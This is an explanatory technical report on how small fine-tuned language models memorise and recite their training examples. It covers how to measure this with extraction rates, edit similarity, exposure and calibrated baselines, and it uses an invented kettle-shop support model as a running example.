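# Verbatim memorisation of fine-tuning examples in small language models, and whether data augmentation reduces it

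## What it means for a fine-tuned model to memorise its examples

Verbatim memorisation is a language model's exact reproduction of a stretch of training text from its weights, with no copy of that text in the prompt. Most research on it concerns large models and the web text used to pretrain them, but it also happens when a small model is fine-tuned on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. The fine-tuned model can leak text, and it may also repeat its training answers where they do not fit, instead of doing the task those answers were meant to teach. Data augmentation, which enlarges the training set with altered or newly written examples, is an obvious remedy to try, but whether it works depends largely on what counts as memorising.

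### From next-token prediction to fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes tokens. Mueller (2026) defines these in *Words, Morphemes, and Characters* as units of input that are usually smaller than words. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. In the lecture notes of Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, for example, "undoubtedly" stays whole but "bestest" is split. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that the model writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model uses this same process to recite an old answer or compose a new one, which is part of why the two are hard to tell apart from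 outside.

The model gets its general command of language from pretraining, which is next-token prediction over a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that dataset consists of pairs, a prompt and the response the model should give to it, and training adjusts the weights to lower a loss. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, write it as

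$$L(\theta) = -\left[\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights, x for the prompt and y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the response. The sum runs over response tokens only. The prompt stays out of the loss, but the model still sees it, and it still affects every prediction.

Training software does not always limit the loss to the response. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation, the loss covers only the response by default when the data come as separate prompts and completions. For other formats, including chat logs stored as lists of messages, it covers the whole sequence by default. Someone who never checks the setting may be training the model to reproduce customers' messages as well as the replies.

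The loss on one example is the sum of the negative log probabilities of its response tokens, which equals the negative log of the probability the model gives to the entire response. It reaches zero only when that probability is 1, so fitting a single pair perfectly means reciting it perfectly. Stopping training earlier can prevent recitation, as can having to fit many other examples with the same weights. A model can also recite a response well before it fits it perfectly. If each token of a 40-token response has probability 0.9, sampling will produce the whole response about 1.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 40), but greedy decoding will produce it every time, since a token with probability 0.9 is always the top choice.

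An epoch is one pass through the training set. With 800 examples in batches of eight, an epoch takes 100 updates of the weights. Hugging Face's default is three epochs, which makes 300 updates, and each response contributes to three of them.

### An example from customer service

A shop that sells kettles might fine-tune a small model on its old support messages. One training prompt is "My kettle arrived with a cracked lid. What should I do?" The response is "Sorry about the lid! Send us a photo within 14 days of delivery and we'll post you a new one for free." In other examples, the shop tells customers that it gives a two-year guarantee.

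Given the training prompt, the fine-tuned model may return the training response word for word, which serves the customer well. This alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model that had learned the shop's policy and tone without memorising the example might write nearly the same thing.

Now suppose a customer writes, "The lid of my kettle cracked after three months. What should I do?" If the model gives the same text, it has matched the new prompt to the old one and recited the old response. The customer is past the 14 days and isn't told about the guarantee. A model that had learned the behaviour would say something like "Sorry about the lid! Our two-year guarantee covers that, so send us a photo and your receipt." This reply shares whole phrases with the training response, which is not a problem.

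*Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) describes the bad case in Codex, an early code-writing model. When problems from the programming site HackerRank were changed slightly, Codex did poorly on them and gave solutions to the original problems. In a milder form, only fragments carry over. *KnowsLM* (2025) reports that LLaMA models fine-tuned on conversations about food tended to recommend restaurants and cafes from the training data when a user asked for recommendations.

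### Memorising, overfitting, copying and learning

Each of these four can occur without the others, and a test that detects one may miss the rest, though people often treat them as the same thing or as opposites.

A model can reproduce a training response exactly without having memorised it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting from 1 to 1000, which many models can do without having trained on that exact string. They also imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both memorise a German paragraph. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so less of that recital relies on memory. They therefore count a string as memorised once the model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss the model could reach by training on everything except that string.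 Memorisation is thus defined for each string, whereas learning is defined by performance over a whole test set.

Extraction tests, which prompt the model and compare its output with the training text, need a baseline of what the model could produce before fine-tuning. If the kettle shop's untuned model already tends to end its messages with "Is there anything else I can help you with?", finding that line in the tuned model's output doesn't show that the model memorised it during fine-tuning. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, discard every sequence that the base model could reproduce before fine-tuning.

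A model overfits when its average loss on held-out validation examples starts to rise while its training loss keeps falling. Models can memorise text before this happens, which contradicts the older view that they memorise because they overfit. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) measured how much models had memorised before validation perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) first rose, and found that the amount generally grew with model size. That study covered ordinary language modelling on Wikipedia text, not fine-tuning on responses, but Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) found something similar for fine-tuning in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*. They tuned models from 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 examples each, and memorisation climbed steeply in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity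 or task performance was at its best. The standard precaution of stopping when validation loss starts to rise can therefore come too late to prevent memorisation.

Whether overfitting implies memorisation is less settled. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) calls overfitting a sufficient but not necessary condition for memorisation. The claim of sufficiency looks too strong for verbatim memorisation. The kettle model might assign so much probability to "Sorry about…" that a held-out reply beginning "Thanks for getting in touch" receives almost none. That alone could raise the validation loss, even if no training response has the correct token ranked first at every step.

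When a test prompt contains the text being tested for, copying from the prompt looks like memorisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues separated the two with canaries, artificial training examples that each carry a known random secret, in this case a four-digit code. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to rewrite emails, and always included the code in the training response. When the training prompt also contained the code, the model learned to copy it. Given a different code at test time, it always wrote that one instead. When the test prompt contained no code, the model did not noticeably favour the correct one among the 10,000 possible codes, even for emails that had appeared 64 times in training. When the code was left out of the training prompt, the model could not copy it from the input, and after 16 appearances in training, greedy decoding recovered the code much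 of the time.

When a customer quotes an order number and the support reply repeats it, the model can copy the number from the customer's message. But when an employee replies "Your parcel leaves on Tuesday" after looking up the date on a screen that isn't in the dataset, the model has no source for the day. It can lower its loss on "Tuesday" only by guessing from patterns in other replies or by memorising this one.

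Fine-tuning is meant to teach a model facts and skills, which is different from memorising examples word for word. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, distinguish verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, where the model can use the content in new wording, and from stylistic memorisation, where it picks up the form but not the content. They trained Llama and Gemma models on documents about invented events and then asked multiple-choice questions. Structured fact sheets improved scores less than varied documents such as news articles and blog posts, even though the model had fitted the fact sheets to near-zero loss. The comparison is imperfect because there were far fewer fact sheets, so the model saw each of them more often. Scores also rose on questions about events left out of training, which suggests that some of the gain came from learning style.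 Still, the results show that a model can memorise a text almost perfectly and gain little ability to answer questions about it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a more extreme version of this in pretraining. They point out that a model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly and still fail when asked which city Lincoln was born in. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people and tested them on the other half. According to a companion paper, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), accuracy was 9.7% when each person had a single biography, and over 96.6% when each had five in different wordings with the sentences shuffled. The gain may not be as large when the rewording comes only at the fine-tuning stage, and Allen-Zhu and Li say that by then it is often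 too late.

A model can also learn a task while reciting almost none of its training text. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model, on several tasks. Using a plagiarism detector, they found no training text in the translation model's output, while the rate for news summarisation was 22.3%, up from 14.0% before fine-tuning. They looked for the inputs of the training examples, not the responses, and the detector also counted rewordings, so we can infer little from these figures about how often a support model will repeat the replies it was trained on. The results do show that fine-tuning does not always work by recitation. Recitation also doesn't always mean that learning has failed, since memorisation and performance on new inputs can rise together.

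### Small models and small private datasets

In this report, a "small" model has up to about 8 billion parameters, which is a conventional boundary. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, and counts most models under 10 billion parameters as small as of 2025.

Small models show no sign of being especially prone to reciting their examples, and Borkar and colleagues found more memorisation in larger ones. Memorisation in small models is a concern because of how people use them. Fine-tuning a small model takes a few GPU-hours and often improves its accuracy. In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, Cersosimo (2026) tuned five models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters for a multiple-choice benchmark of only 1,085 questions, and accuracy on 108 held-out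 questions rose by between 5.6 and 26.9 percentage points. A company may also want to keep the system on its own premises, which is one reason *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) examines fine-tuned small models for the same purpose as the kettle shop's.

The datasets in these projects tend to be small and private. Zeng and colleagues mention medical conversations used to train a diagnostic chatbot. Running the model locally lets users avoid sending their questions to an outside company, but *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) warns that this does not guarantee privacy, because logs, disks and telemetry can still leak. Memorised training text is another source of leaks, since it is stored in the weights on every device that has a copy of the model.

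The other problem is unreliable behaviour, which evaluation can hide. If the shop tests its model on messages that closely resemble the training prompts, a model that has memorised its examples will score as well as one that has learned the policy. The test set can reveal the difference only if it includes cases unlike the training prompts, such as the lid that cracked after three months.

### Kinds of data augmentation

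The term covers several procedures, which change different parts of an example:

- Token substitution swaps, inserts or deletes a few words ("cracked lid" becomes "broken lid"). The result is a fuzzy duplicate, in which long fragments of the original still match.
- Paraphrase rewords the prompt, the response or both, keeping the meaning but little of the original word sequence.
- New prompts for the same task add further situations, such as a dented base or a missing cable, each with a response that fits it.
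- Several responses per prompt pair one question with a number of acceptable answers in different words.
- Wholly synthetic examples have a new prompt and a new response, typically written by a larger "teacher" model to fill gaps in the data, a practice that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a supplement to human-written examples.

The SFT loss gives some reason to expect that varying the responses and rewording only the prompts will affect memorisation differently. If one prompt has k different responses, all equally frequent, the average loss on them cannot fall below log k, because the model cannot give each of them probability 1 (though greedy decoding may still recite one of them). Rewording only the prompts could instead encourage memorisation, because it repeats the responses. Adding four new versions of each prompt, all with the original response, makes the dataset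 five times as large, and the model then trains on every response five times per epoch.

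## How to measure memorised responses

The basic test is to give the model its training prompts and count how many of its answers match the training responses. It is harder to decide how close an answer must be to count as a match, and to estimate how many matches the model would have produced without memorising anything.

### The procedure

1. Choose the examples. With a few hundred or a few thousand, the tester can use them all. A larger set calls for a random sample.
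2. Choose what the model sees, which is either the training prompt alone or the prompt plus the first k tokens of the response. The chat format should be the one used in training.
3. Decode greedily, so that the result does not depend on chance, and let the model write at least as many tokens as the response contains.
4. Compare the output with the training response. It is safer to compare text than token numbers, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way.
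5. Run the untuned base model through the same steps and discard every example that it already reproduces, as Borkar and colleagues do.

Supplying the prompt alone shows what a customer would see. Adding the first few tokens of the original response makes the test more sensitive. For example, the kettle shop's model might open with "Sorry to hear that!" instead of "Sorry about the lid!" and continue with a different reply, but it may recite the rest of the original response if given the opening. Rates from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Testing whether the model recites a response where it doesn't fit requires altered prompts, such as the one about the lid that cracked after three months.

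Training software often reports token accuracy, the share of positions at which the model's top choice is correct when it is given the correct preceding tokens. Supplying those tokens is called teacher forcing, and *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it can overestimate reproduction. A model may get 23 of 24 tokens right this way, but when it generates freely, its one mistake can change the rest of the reply. The study uses teacher forcing only to find candidate texts, then keeps those that the model also comes close to reproducing when it generates 20 tokens by itself.

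### How many tokens to supply and how many to test

The standard definition concerns a prefix and the suffix that follows it in a training example. In the form that Slack and Al Moubayed use, a suffix is k-extractable if the model, given a prefix of k tokens and decoding greedily, generates a string that contains the suffix exactly. The extraction rate is then

$$\text{extraction rate} = \frac{\text{examples whose suffix the model reproduces}}{\text{examples tested}} \times 100\%$$

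Studies of pretraining data commonly give the model 50 tokens and compare its output with the next 50, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) do in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. This requires 100 tokens of text, but the kettle reply has about 24. For fine-tuning data, Slack and Al Moubayed give the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens and test the next 20. They found that sequences shorter than 12 tokens often recur across different texts, and that requiring prefixes longer than 20 tokens excluded too many of their examples.

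Their pairs can come from anywhere in a training example, including the input. Some of their datasets have answers as short as "yes" or "no", so a 20-token suffix there must be mostly input text. Their rates therefore measure memorisation of any part of an example, not just the response. A measure of memorised responses should keep the whole suffix inside the response.

With short replies this leaves little to test. If the first 12 tokens of the kettle reply are used as the prefix, only 12 remain, and a model can more easily produce a short suffix without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often that happens in a large pretrained model, OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They gave it 50-token openings from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and from 5,000 passages written after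 its training ended. It reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate could have come from predictable text. With 50-token suffixes the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, so only about a twentieth could have.

### Comparing the two texts

Let y be the training response (or the tested part of it) and ŷ the model's output. Exact match is 1 if ŷ = y and 0 otherwise. It is easy to interpret, but an output that differs from y only by an added comma scores 0.

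The longest shared span is the length of the longest run of consecutive tokens that appears in both texts:

$$\text{span}(\hat{y}, y) = \max\{\,n : \text{some } n\text{-token sequence occurs in both } \hat{y} \text{ and } y\,\}$$

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, use a stricter variant. They prompt the model with stretches of 8 to 64 tokens from a text, let it generate 64 more, and count how many match the original before the first mismatch. The score is the highest count over all prompts. A span measure can still detect copying when the output has a stray comma, but it counts stock sentences such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?" the same way as distinctive ones.

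N-gram overlap is the share of the response's n-token sequences that also occur in the output:

$$\text{overlap}_n(\hat{y}, y) = \frac{\left|\text{ngrams}_n(\hat{y}) \cap \text{ngrams}_n(y)\right|}{\left|\text{ngrams}_n(y)\right|}$$

Slack and Al Moubayed combine n-gram overlap for n = 4, 5 and 6. The order of the matching n-grams doesn't matter, so this measure detects partial recitation, but it also counts stock phrases scattered through an otherwise new reply.

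Edit similarity uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other:

$$\text{sim}(\hat{y}, y) = 1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(\hat{y}, y)}{\max(|\hat{y}|, |y|)}$$

A common rule counts a similarity of at least 0.9 as near-verbatim. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) uses the equivalent distance threshold of 0.1.

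The table uses these measures to score three possible outputs against the kettle reply from the training data: "Sorry about the lid! Send us a photo within 14 days of delivery and we'll post you a new one for free." Each word or punctuation mark counts as one token, and capitals are ignored.

| Output | Exact match | Longest shared span | 4- to 6-gram overlap | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
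| The same reply with a comma after "delivery" | No | 14 tokens | 80% | 0.96 |
| "Sorry about the lid! Our two-year guarantee covers that, so send us a photo and your receipt." | No | 5 tokens | 7% | 0.29 |
| "We're sorry the lid broke. Please send a picture within two weeks and we will mail a free replacement." | No | 2 tokens | 0% | 0.25 |

Exact match gives all three replies the same score, though the first is plainly recited from the training response. The other measures separate the first reply from the other two. None of them distinguishes the third reply, which has nearly the same content as the training response in different words. Edit similarity even scores it below the second reply, which states a different policy.

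### What greedy exact matching misses

Greedy decoding produces only one output, but the model customers use may sample its answers. If the whole response has probability p(y | x), or p for short, the chance that it appears at least once in n sampled answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A greedy test misses a response with p = 0.01 if it isn't the greedy output, yet that response has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 299 sampled answers. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which the greedy output of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model differs slightly from the book, but sampling produces the exact passage about one time in seven.

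Computing p takes no sampling, since one pass over the known text gives every token's probability. Near-verbatim versions are harder. Their total probability is

$$p_{\varepsilon}(y \mid x) = \sum_{v\,:\,\text{Lev}(v,\,y) \le \varepsilon} p(v \mid x)$$

and for a 50-token text there are over a trillion versions with just one or two tokens substituted. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore keep only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, and at the end add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the target. The result is a lower bound, and it costs about as much as drawing 20 samples.

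One test used OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its pretraining data. Greedy exact matching identified 0.61% of the passages as memorised. Allowing up to five token edits in the greedy output raised that to 1.62%. Counting every passage whose exact text had at least a 0.1% chance of being sampled gave 1.42%, and allowing both sampling and edits gave 2.57%, about four times the greedy exact rate. Rates on passages written after the training cutoff stayed near zero, so the increase was not just noise.

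A near-verbatim output can differ from the original in trivial ways, such as a space after a dash. For *The Great Gatsby* and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 76 of 240 extractable passages counted as extractable only when near-verbatim matches were accepted. These figures are for pretraining text, and short fine-tuning responses may behave differently, but there is little reason to expect small differences in punctuation and spacing to affect the count less.

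### Exposure and membership inference

The tests so far can miss a weak trace of memorisation, because the model has to produce the text or at least give it a sizeable probability. With canaries, the tester can measure something fainter. The secret comes from a known set of candidates, so the tester can have the model score every candidate and see where the true one ranks. If the set has N members and the true secret has rank r,

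$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

Schwarzschild and colleagues use four-digit codes, so N = 10,000. A code at rank 1 has the maximum exposure, log₂ 10,000, or about 13.29. At rank 100, the exposure is 13.29 − 6.64, or about 6.64. At rank 5,000, the middle of the list and a typical place for a code the model has never seen, it is 1. Each extra point means the rank has halved. Since the maximum depends on N, a score of 10 doesn't mean the same thing for a four-digit code as for a six-digit one.

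A secret can have high exposure even if the model never reveals it. Suppose the true code is 2893 and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, far above any other code, while the thousand codes beginning with 7 share a probability of 0.5 evenly. The true code ranks first and so has the maximum exposure, but greedy decoding starts with 7 and never reaches it. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore report recovery separately. Exposure is also measured on artificial secrets, called canaries, and it is uncertain how well the results apply to ordinary replies, partly because they depend on how the canaries are designed.

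Membership inference asks whether a given example was in the training set at all. A simple version compares the tuned model with the base model and guesses "yes" if the response has become sufficiently more probable per token:

$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\right] > \tau$$

A response can pass this test when its probability has risen from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁹, even though a customer is still very unlikely to receive it. Fine-tuning also makes unseen replies in the shop's style more probable, so the shop has to set the threshold τ using replies it held back from training. Published tests of membership inference often get this comparison wrong. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that the member and non-member texts in existing testbeds come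 from different distributions, so a method can succeed by detecting that difference instead of membership. The shop already knows which responses it trained on, so membership inference is useful to it mainly as a sensitive warning sign of memorisation.

### Is similar meaning memorisation?

A looser approach compares meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If e(y) is the vector for a text y, scaled to length 1, the similarity of two texts ŷ and y is the dot product e(ŷ) · e(y), which is 1 when the vectors are identical.

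In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared embedding similarity with string matching on OLMo 2 13B, whose 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples are public. They generated many texts with the model and searched the training set for the example closest to each. Hardly any outputs counted as memorised by edit similarity at the usual threshold of 0.9, but far more did by embedding similarity at a threshold of 0.95. They concluded that string matching undercounted memorised outputs by a factor of at least ten.

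The paper's main example is a multiple-choice arithmetic problem. The model reproduced the question, the correct answer and most of the working, but changed the wrong options. The output and the original scored 0.986 on embedding similarity and 0.699 on edit similarity. Most readers would call this memorisation, and the longest shared span or n-gram overlap would probably have detected it too. At least part of the tenfold gap may therefore reflect the weakness of edit similarity, which also penalised longer outputs, rather than memorised text that the model reworded.

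Whether closeness in meaning should count as memorisation depends on the purpose. Barbero and colleagues wanted to know whether a model reveals valuable training data, and a reworded example is nearly as valuable as the original. Zeng and colleagues also count reworded content as memorisation in fine-tuned models. But the measure is seriously flawed for detecting recited responses when the tester supplies the training prompt, because the prompt already fixes the subject and any competent answer will be close in meaning to the training response. The third reply in the table would score high, and so would a reply from a model that had learned the returns policy without memorising any of the wording. OLMo 2's match with one particular problem out of 939,000 was informative because the model had produced both the question and the answer.

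Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue that it is hard to design a measure of similarity in meaning that doesn't confuse memorisation with generalisation. Setting the threshold is also difficult, and Barbero and colleagues chose 0.95 by reading examples. Embedding scores are still useful for deciding which outputs a person should read first, but counting the high scores doesn't give the number of memorised responses.

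### Matches that are not memorisation

Ideally, the tester would compare models that had trained on an example with models that had not. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, restate this as counterfactual memorisation:

$$\text{mem}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{score on } (x, y) \text{ after training with it}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{score on } (x, y) \text{ after training without it}\right]$$

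Doing this for every example requires many training runs. Subtracting the base model's matches takes much less compute and works well for phrases the model learned in pretraining, but it cannot account for what the model learned from the other fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning on 499 replies in the shop's style, a model may well produce the 500th without training on it, while the base model would produce nothing close to it.

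A better baseline for that is a set of held-out pairs from the same source. The tester runs the tuned model on them in exactly the same way, and any match must come from predictability. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues define the calibrated memorisation rate as

$$M = G - \text{FPR}$$

where G is the share of training examples that the model reproduces and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of comparable unseen examples that it reproduces. This corrects the overall rate, but does not say which individual matches are false.

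Several kinds of response produce false positives:

**Stock phrases.** A rule that flags any text the model recalls well will flag "Good morning", as Ghosh and colleagues point out. Tiwari and colleagues check for this by comparing the response's probability after its own prompt with its average probability after c other prompts, q₁ to q_c, from the training data:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(y \mid q_i)}$$

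A ratio near 1 means that the text is likely whatever the prompt. In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, this was true of 55% to 90% of the pretraining sequences that a standard test would label memorised. The ratio can mislead when the model has been fine-tuned. If the kettle model had memorised "Sorry about the lid! Send us a photo…" so thoroughly that it gave this reply to every complaint, the ratio would fall towards 1, and the worst case of memorisation in the dataset would be mistaken for a stock phrase. Running the same check on the base model would reveal the mistake, because the reply would be improbable there after every prompt.

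If the response is "Refund" or "Yes", a correct model has to match it, so a match doesn't show memorisation. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* drops targets of fewer than 10 tokens for this reason. Longer responses can also have only one right answer. A shop's returns address may run to 20 tokens, and the base model won't know it, so a match shows that the fine-tuned model stored the address, as the shop wanted. It is best to report such responses separately.

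**Text supplied in the prompt.** The code-completion study also drops examples whose prompt and target are too similar, with a normalised edit distance below 0.5. Without such a check, copying from the prompt can look like memorisation. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word, it succeeded for 70.1% of training passages but also for 70.6% of unseen ones. Copying can also be less obvious. Huang and colleagues examined rare pretraining sequences that a 6.9-billion-parameter model seemed to have memorised. In 54% of cases, the text followed a template and the prompt usually supplied the variable parts. Another 17% continued a pattern such as a number sequence, 8% combined frequent patterns, and 21% differed only in spacing, punctuation or wording from text that appeared elsewhere.

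A model can reproduce a sequence verbatim even if that exact sequence was not in its training data. Liu and colleagues trained models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete from the first. When they deleted those sequences from the data and trained again, the models still completed up to 40% of them verbatim. The data contained near-duplicates of every such sequence they looked up. When they also deleted every passage that shared any five consecutive tokens with one of the collected sequences, the models completed only about 1%, and these were mostly predictable, such as a list of months.

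Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that n-gram overlap is a poor way to define what was in a training set. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate is effectively training data, so completing it still shows memorisation. Either position is a reason to search the dataset for near-copies when measuring a fine-tuned model. Otherwise a "held-out" reply may have a near-copy in the training set, and the match between the model's output and that reply will inflate the baseline.

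In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on up to 2,000 corrupted copies of a single text. In one version, they replaced tokens at different random positions in each copy, so no long stretch of the original remained intact. When half the tokens in each copy were replaced, even the 0.5-billion-parameter model could write out the original text. A tester who trains on an augmented dataset of altered copies should therefore still test for the original responses, even those that no longer appear word for word in the training set.

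### A worked example

Suppose the kettle shop fine-tunes a model on 500 pairs and tests it with the training prompts alone. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Responses tested | Exact matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 500 | 90 | 18.0% |
| After removing those the base model reproduces | 486 | 76 | 15.6% |
| After removing those under 10 tokens | 376 | 35 | 9.3% |

The base model already reproduces 14 of the 500 responses, mostly polite closing lines. Of the remaining 486, 110 are very short, such as "Yes, we ship to Ireland", and these account for 41 matches. Both groups have to be removed from the number tested as well as the number matched, which leaves 35 matches out of 376 responses, or about 9%. Dividing 35 by the original 500 would give 7%, which understates the rate among the responses for which the test is valid.

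The shop also held back 100 pairs that pass the same filters and have no near-copies in the training set. The tuned model reproduces one of them. The method of Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues adds one to both counts as a safety margin, which gives a false-positive rate of 2/101, or 2.0%, and a calibrated rate of 9.3 − 2.0 = 7.3%. This estimate is imprecise because there are only 100 controls. With one match, the 95% confidence interval for the true false-positive rate runs from almost zero to 5.4%, so the calibrated rate could be as low as about 4%.

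If the shop also counts outputs with an edit similarity of at least 0.9 as matches, the 35 matches might become 57, or 15.2% of the 376. The shop would then have to run the base model and the held-out pairs again under the looser rule. The same model can have a rate of 18.0%, 9.3%, 7.3% or 15.2%, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without the prompt, matching rule and exclusions used to calculate it.

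## How much small models memorise, and how early it starts

After full fine-tuning (which updates all of the weights) on a few thousand examples, a small model can usually complete about 10% to 20% of them word for word, or nearly so, when given the start of each. Other training conditions and tests give rates from near zero to 100%. The rate depends mainly on how many times the model trains on each response, the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) and how many weights the training can change.

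### Rates after full fine-tuning

The broadest measurements come from Slack and Al Moubayed, who trained models for up to eight epochs on 11 datasets, including film reviews with sentiment labels, news summaries and open-ended instructions. The table gives the share of training examples for which each model reproduced a 20-token continuation exactly. Each figure is an average over ten runs and three prefix lengths.

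| Model | Question answering | Summarisation | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 9.7% | 12.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 12.8% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7% | 17.5% | 19.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.4% | 18.5% | 20.9% | 18.0% |

These figures are only a rough guide to how many replies a support model would recite. The loss covered every token, and matches could come from the input as well as the response. In the question-answering data, much of the input is Wikipedia paragraphs and PubMed abstracts, which were probably also in the pretraining data. The rate includes any matches the untuned model could have produced. The instruction-following column is closest to the kettle shop's case, because many of those examples have free-form responses.

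Much longer training raises the rate considerably. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,000 invented names, each with a ten-digit ID, for 50 epochs to encourage memorisation. Given a name, the model produced the whole ID 73% of the time and got an average of 7.4 digits right before its first mistake. For names outside the training set, the average was 0.12 digits, about what guessing would achieve.

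### How early it starts

Slack and Al Moubayed observed that memorisation rose early, before validation perplexity or task accuracy was at its best, in both the 1.4- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models and with both of their training methods. The methods were instruction tuning, which keeps the task instruction, such as "Write a one-sentence summary", and domain adaptation, which removes it and leaves the rest of the text.

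Instruction tuning led to more memorisation overall, especially in the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model) with the best validation perplexity. Checkpoints with the best task accuracy had memorised less. Slack and Al Moubayed suggest that accuracy depends more on abilities the model already has from pretraining, so it peaks when the model has memorised less.

One epoch before a model first recited an example exactly, its output for that example usually showed unusually high n-gram overlap compared with examples it never memorised. The kettle model might insert "send us a photo within 14 days of delivery" into an otherwise new reply after the first epoch, then recite the whole reply after the second. Measuring overlap after each epoch can give some warning of memorisation, and Slack and Al Moubayed also use it to decide when to stop training. The warning is weaker in smaller models, where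 overlap differed less between examples that were about to be memorised and those that never were. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, examples that became extractable in later epochs showed less overlap beforehand than those that became extractable early.

Similarly, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that much of the memorisation in Pythia-1B happens early in pretraining. But this means early in one very long run over web-scale text, so the result is little help in deciding which epoch of fine-tuning to watch.

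### Can a model memorise from a single exposure?

People who fine-tuned models noticed fast memorisation before researchers measured it. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, a post on fast.ai, Howard and Whitaker (2023) described training a model on multiple-choice science questions for three epochs. The training loss dropped suddenly at the start of the second and third epochs, from about 0.8 to 0.5 and then to below 0.2, and barely changed during the rest of each.

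A sudden drop in loss at the start of a new epoch means that the model does better on questions it has already seen. If it had been learning only general rules, the new epoch would have made no difference. Howard and Whitaker first suspected a software bug, but other people reported the same drops with different training code, and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA.

They then ran two epochs with the questions in the same order, raising and lowering the learning rate within each epoch. In the second epoch, the loss fell sharply on questions the model had first seen at a high learning rate, then rose again on those it had first seen at a low one. This fits their explanation that the model remembered questions after one exposure if the update was large enough.

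Overconfidence also explains why, in their later three-epoch run, validation loss got worse in the last epoch while accuracy on the same held-out questions kept improving. The model chose the right answer more often, but it gave higher probabilities to its wrong answers, which increased the loss.

The post shows that one exposure can leave a clear trace, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model can recite a response. Each question had five options, and losses of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 correspond to typical probabilities of about 45%, 61% and 82% for the correct option. To recite a support reply, the model has to get every token right.

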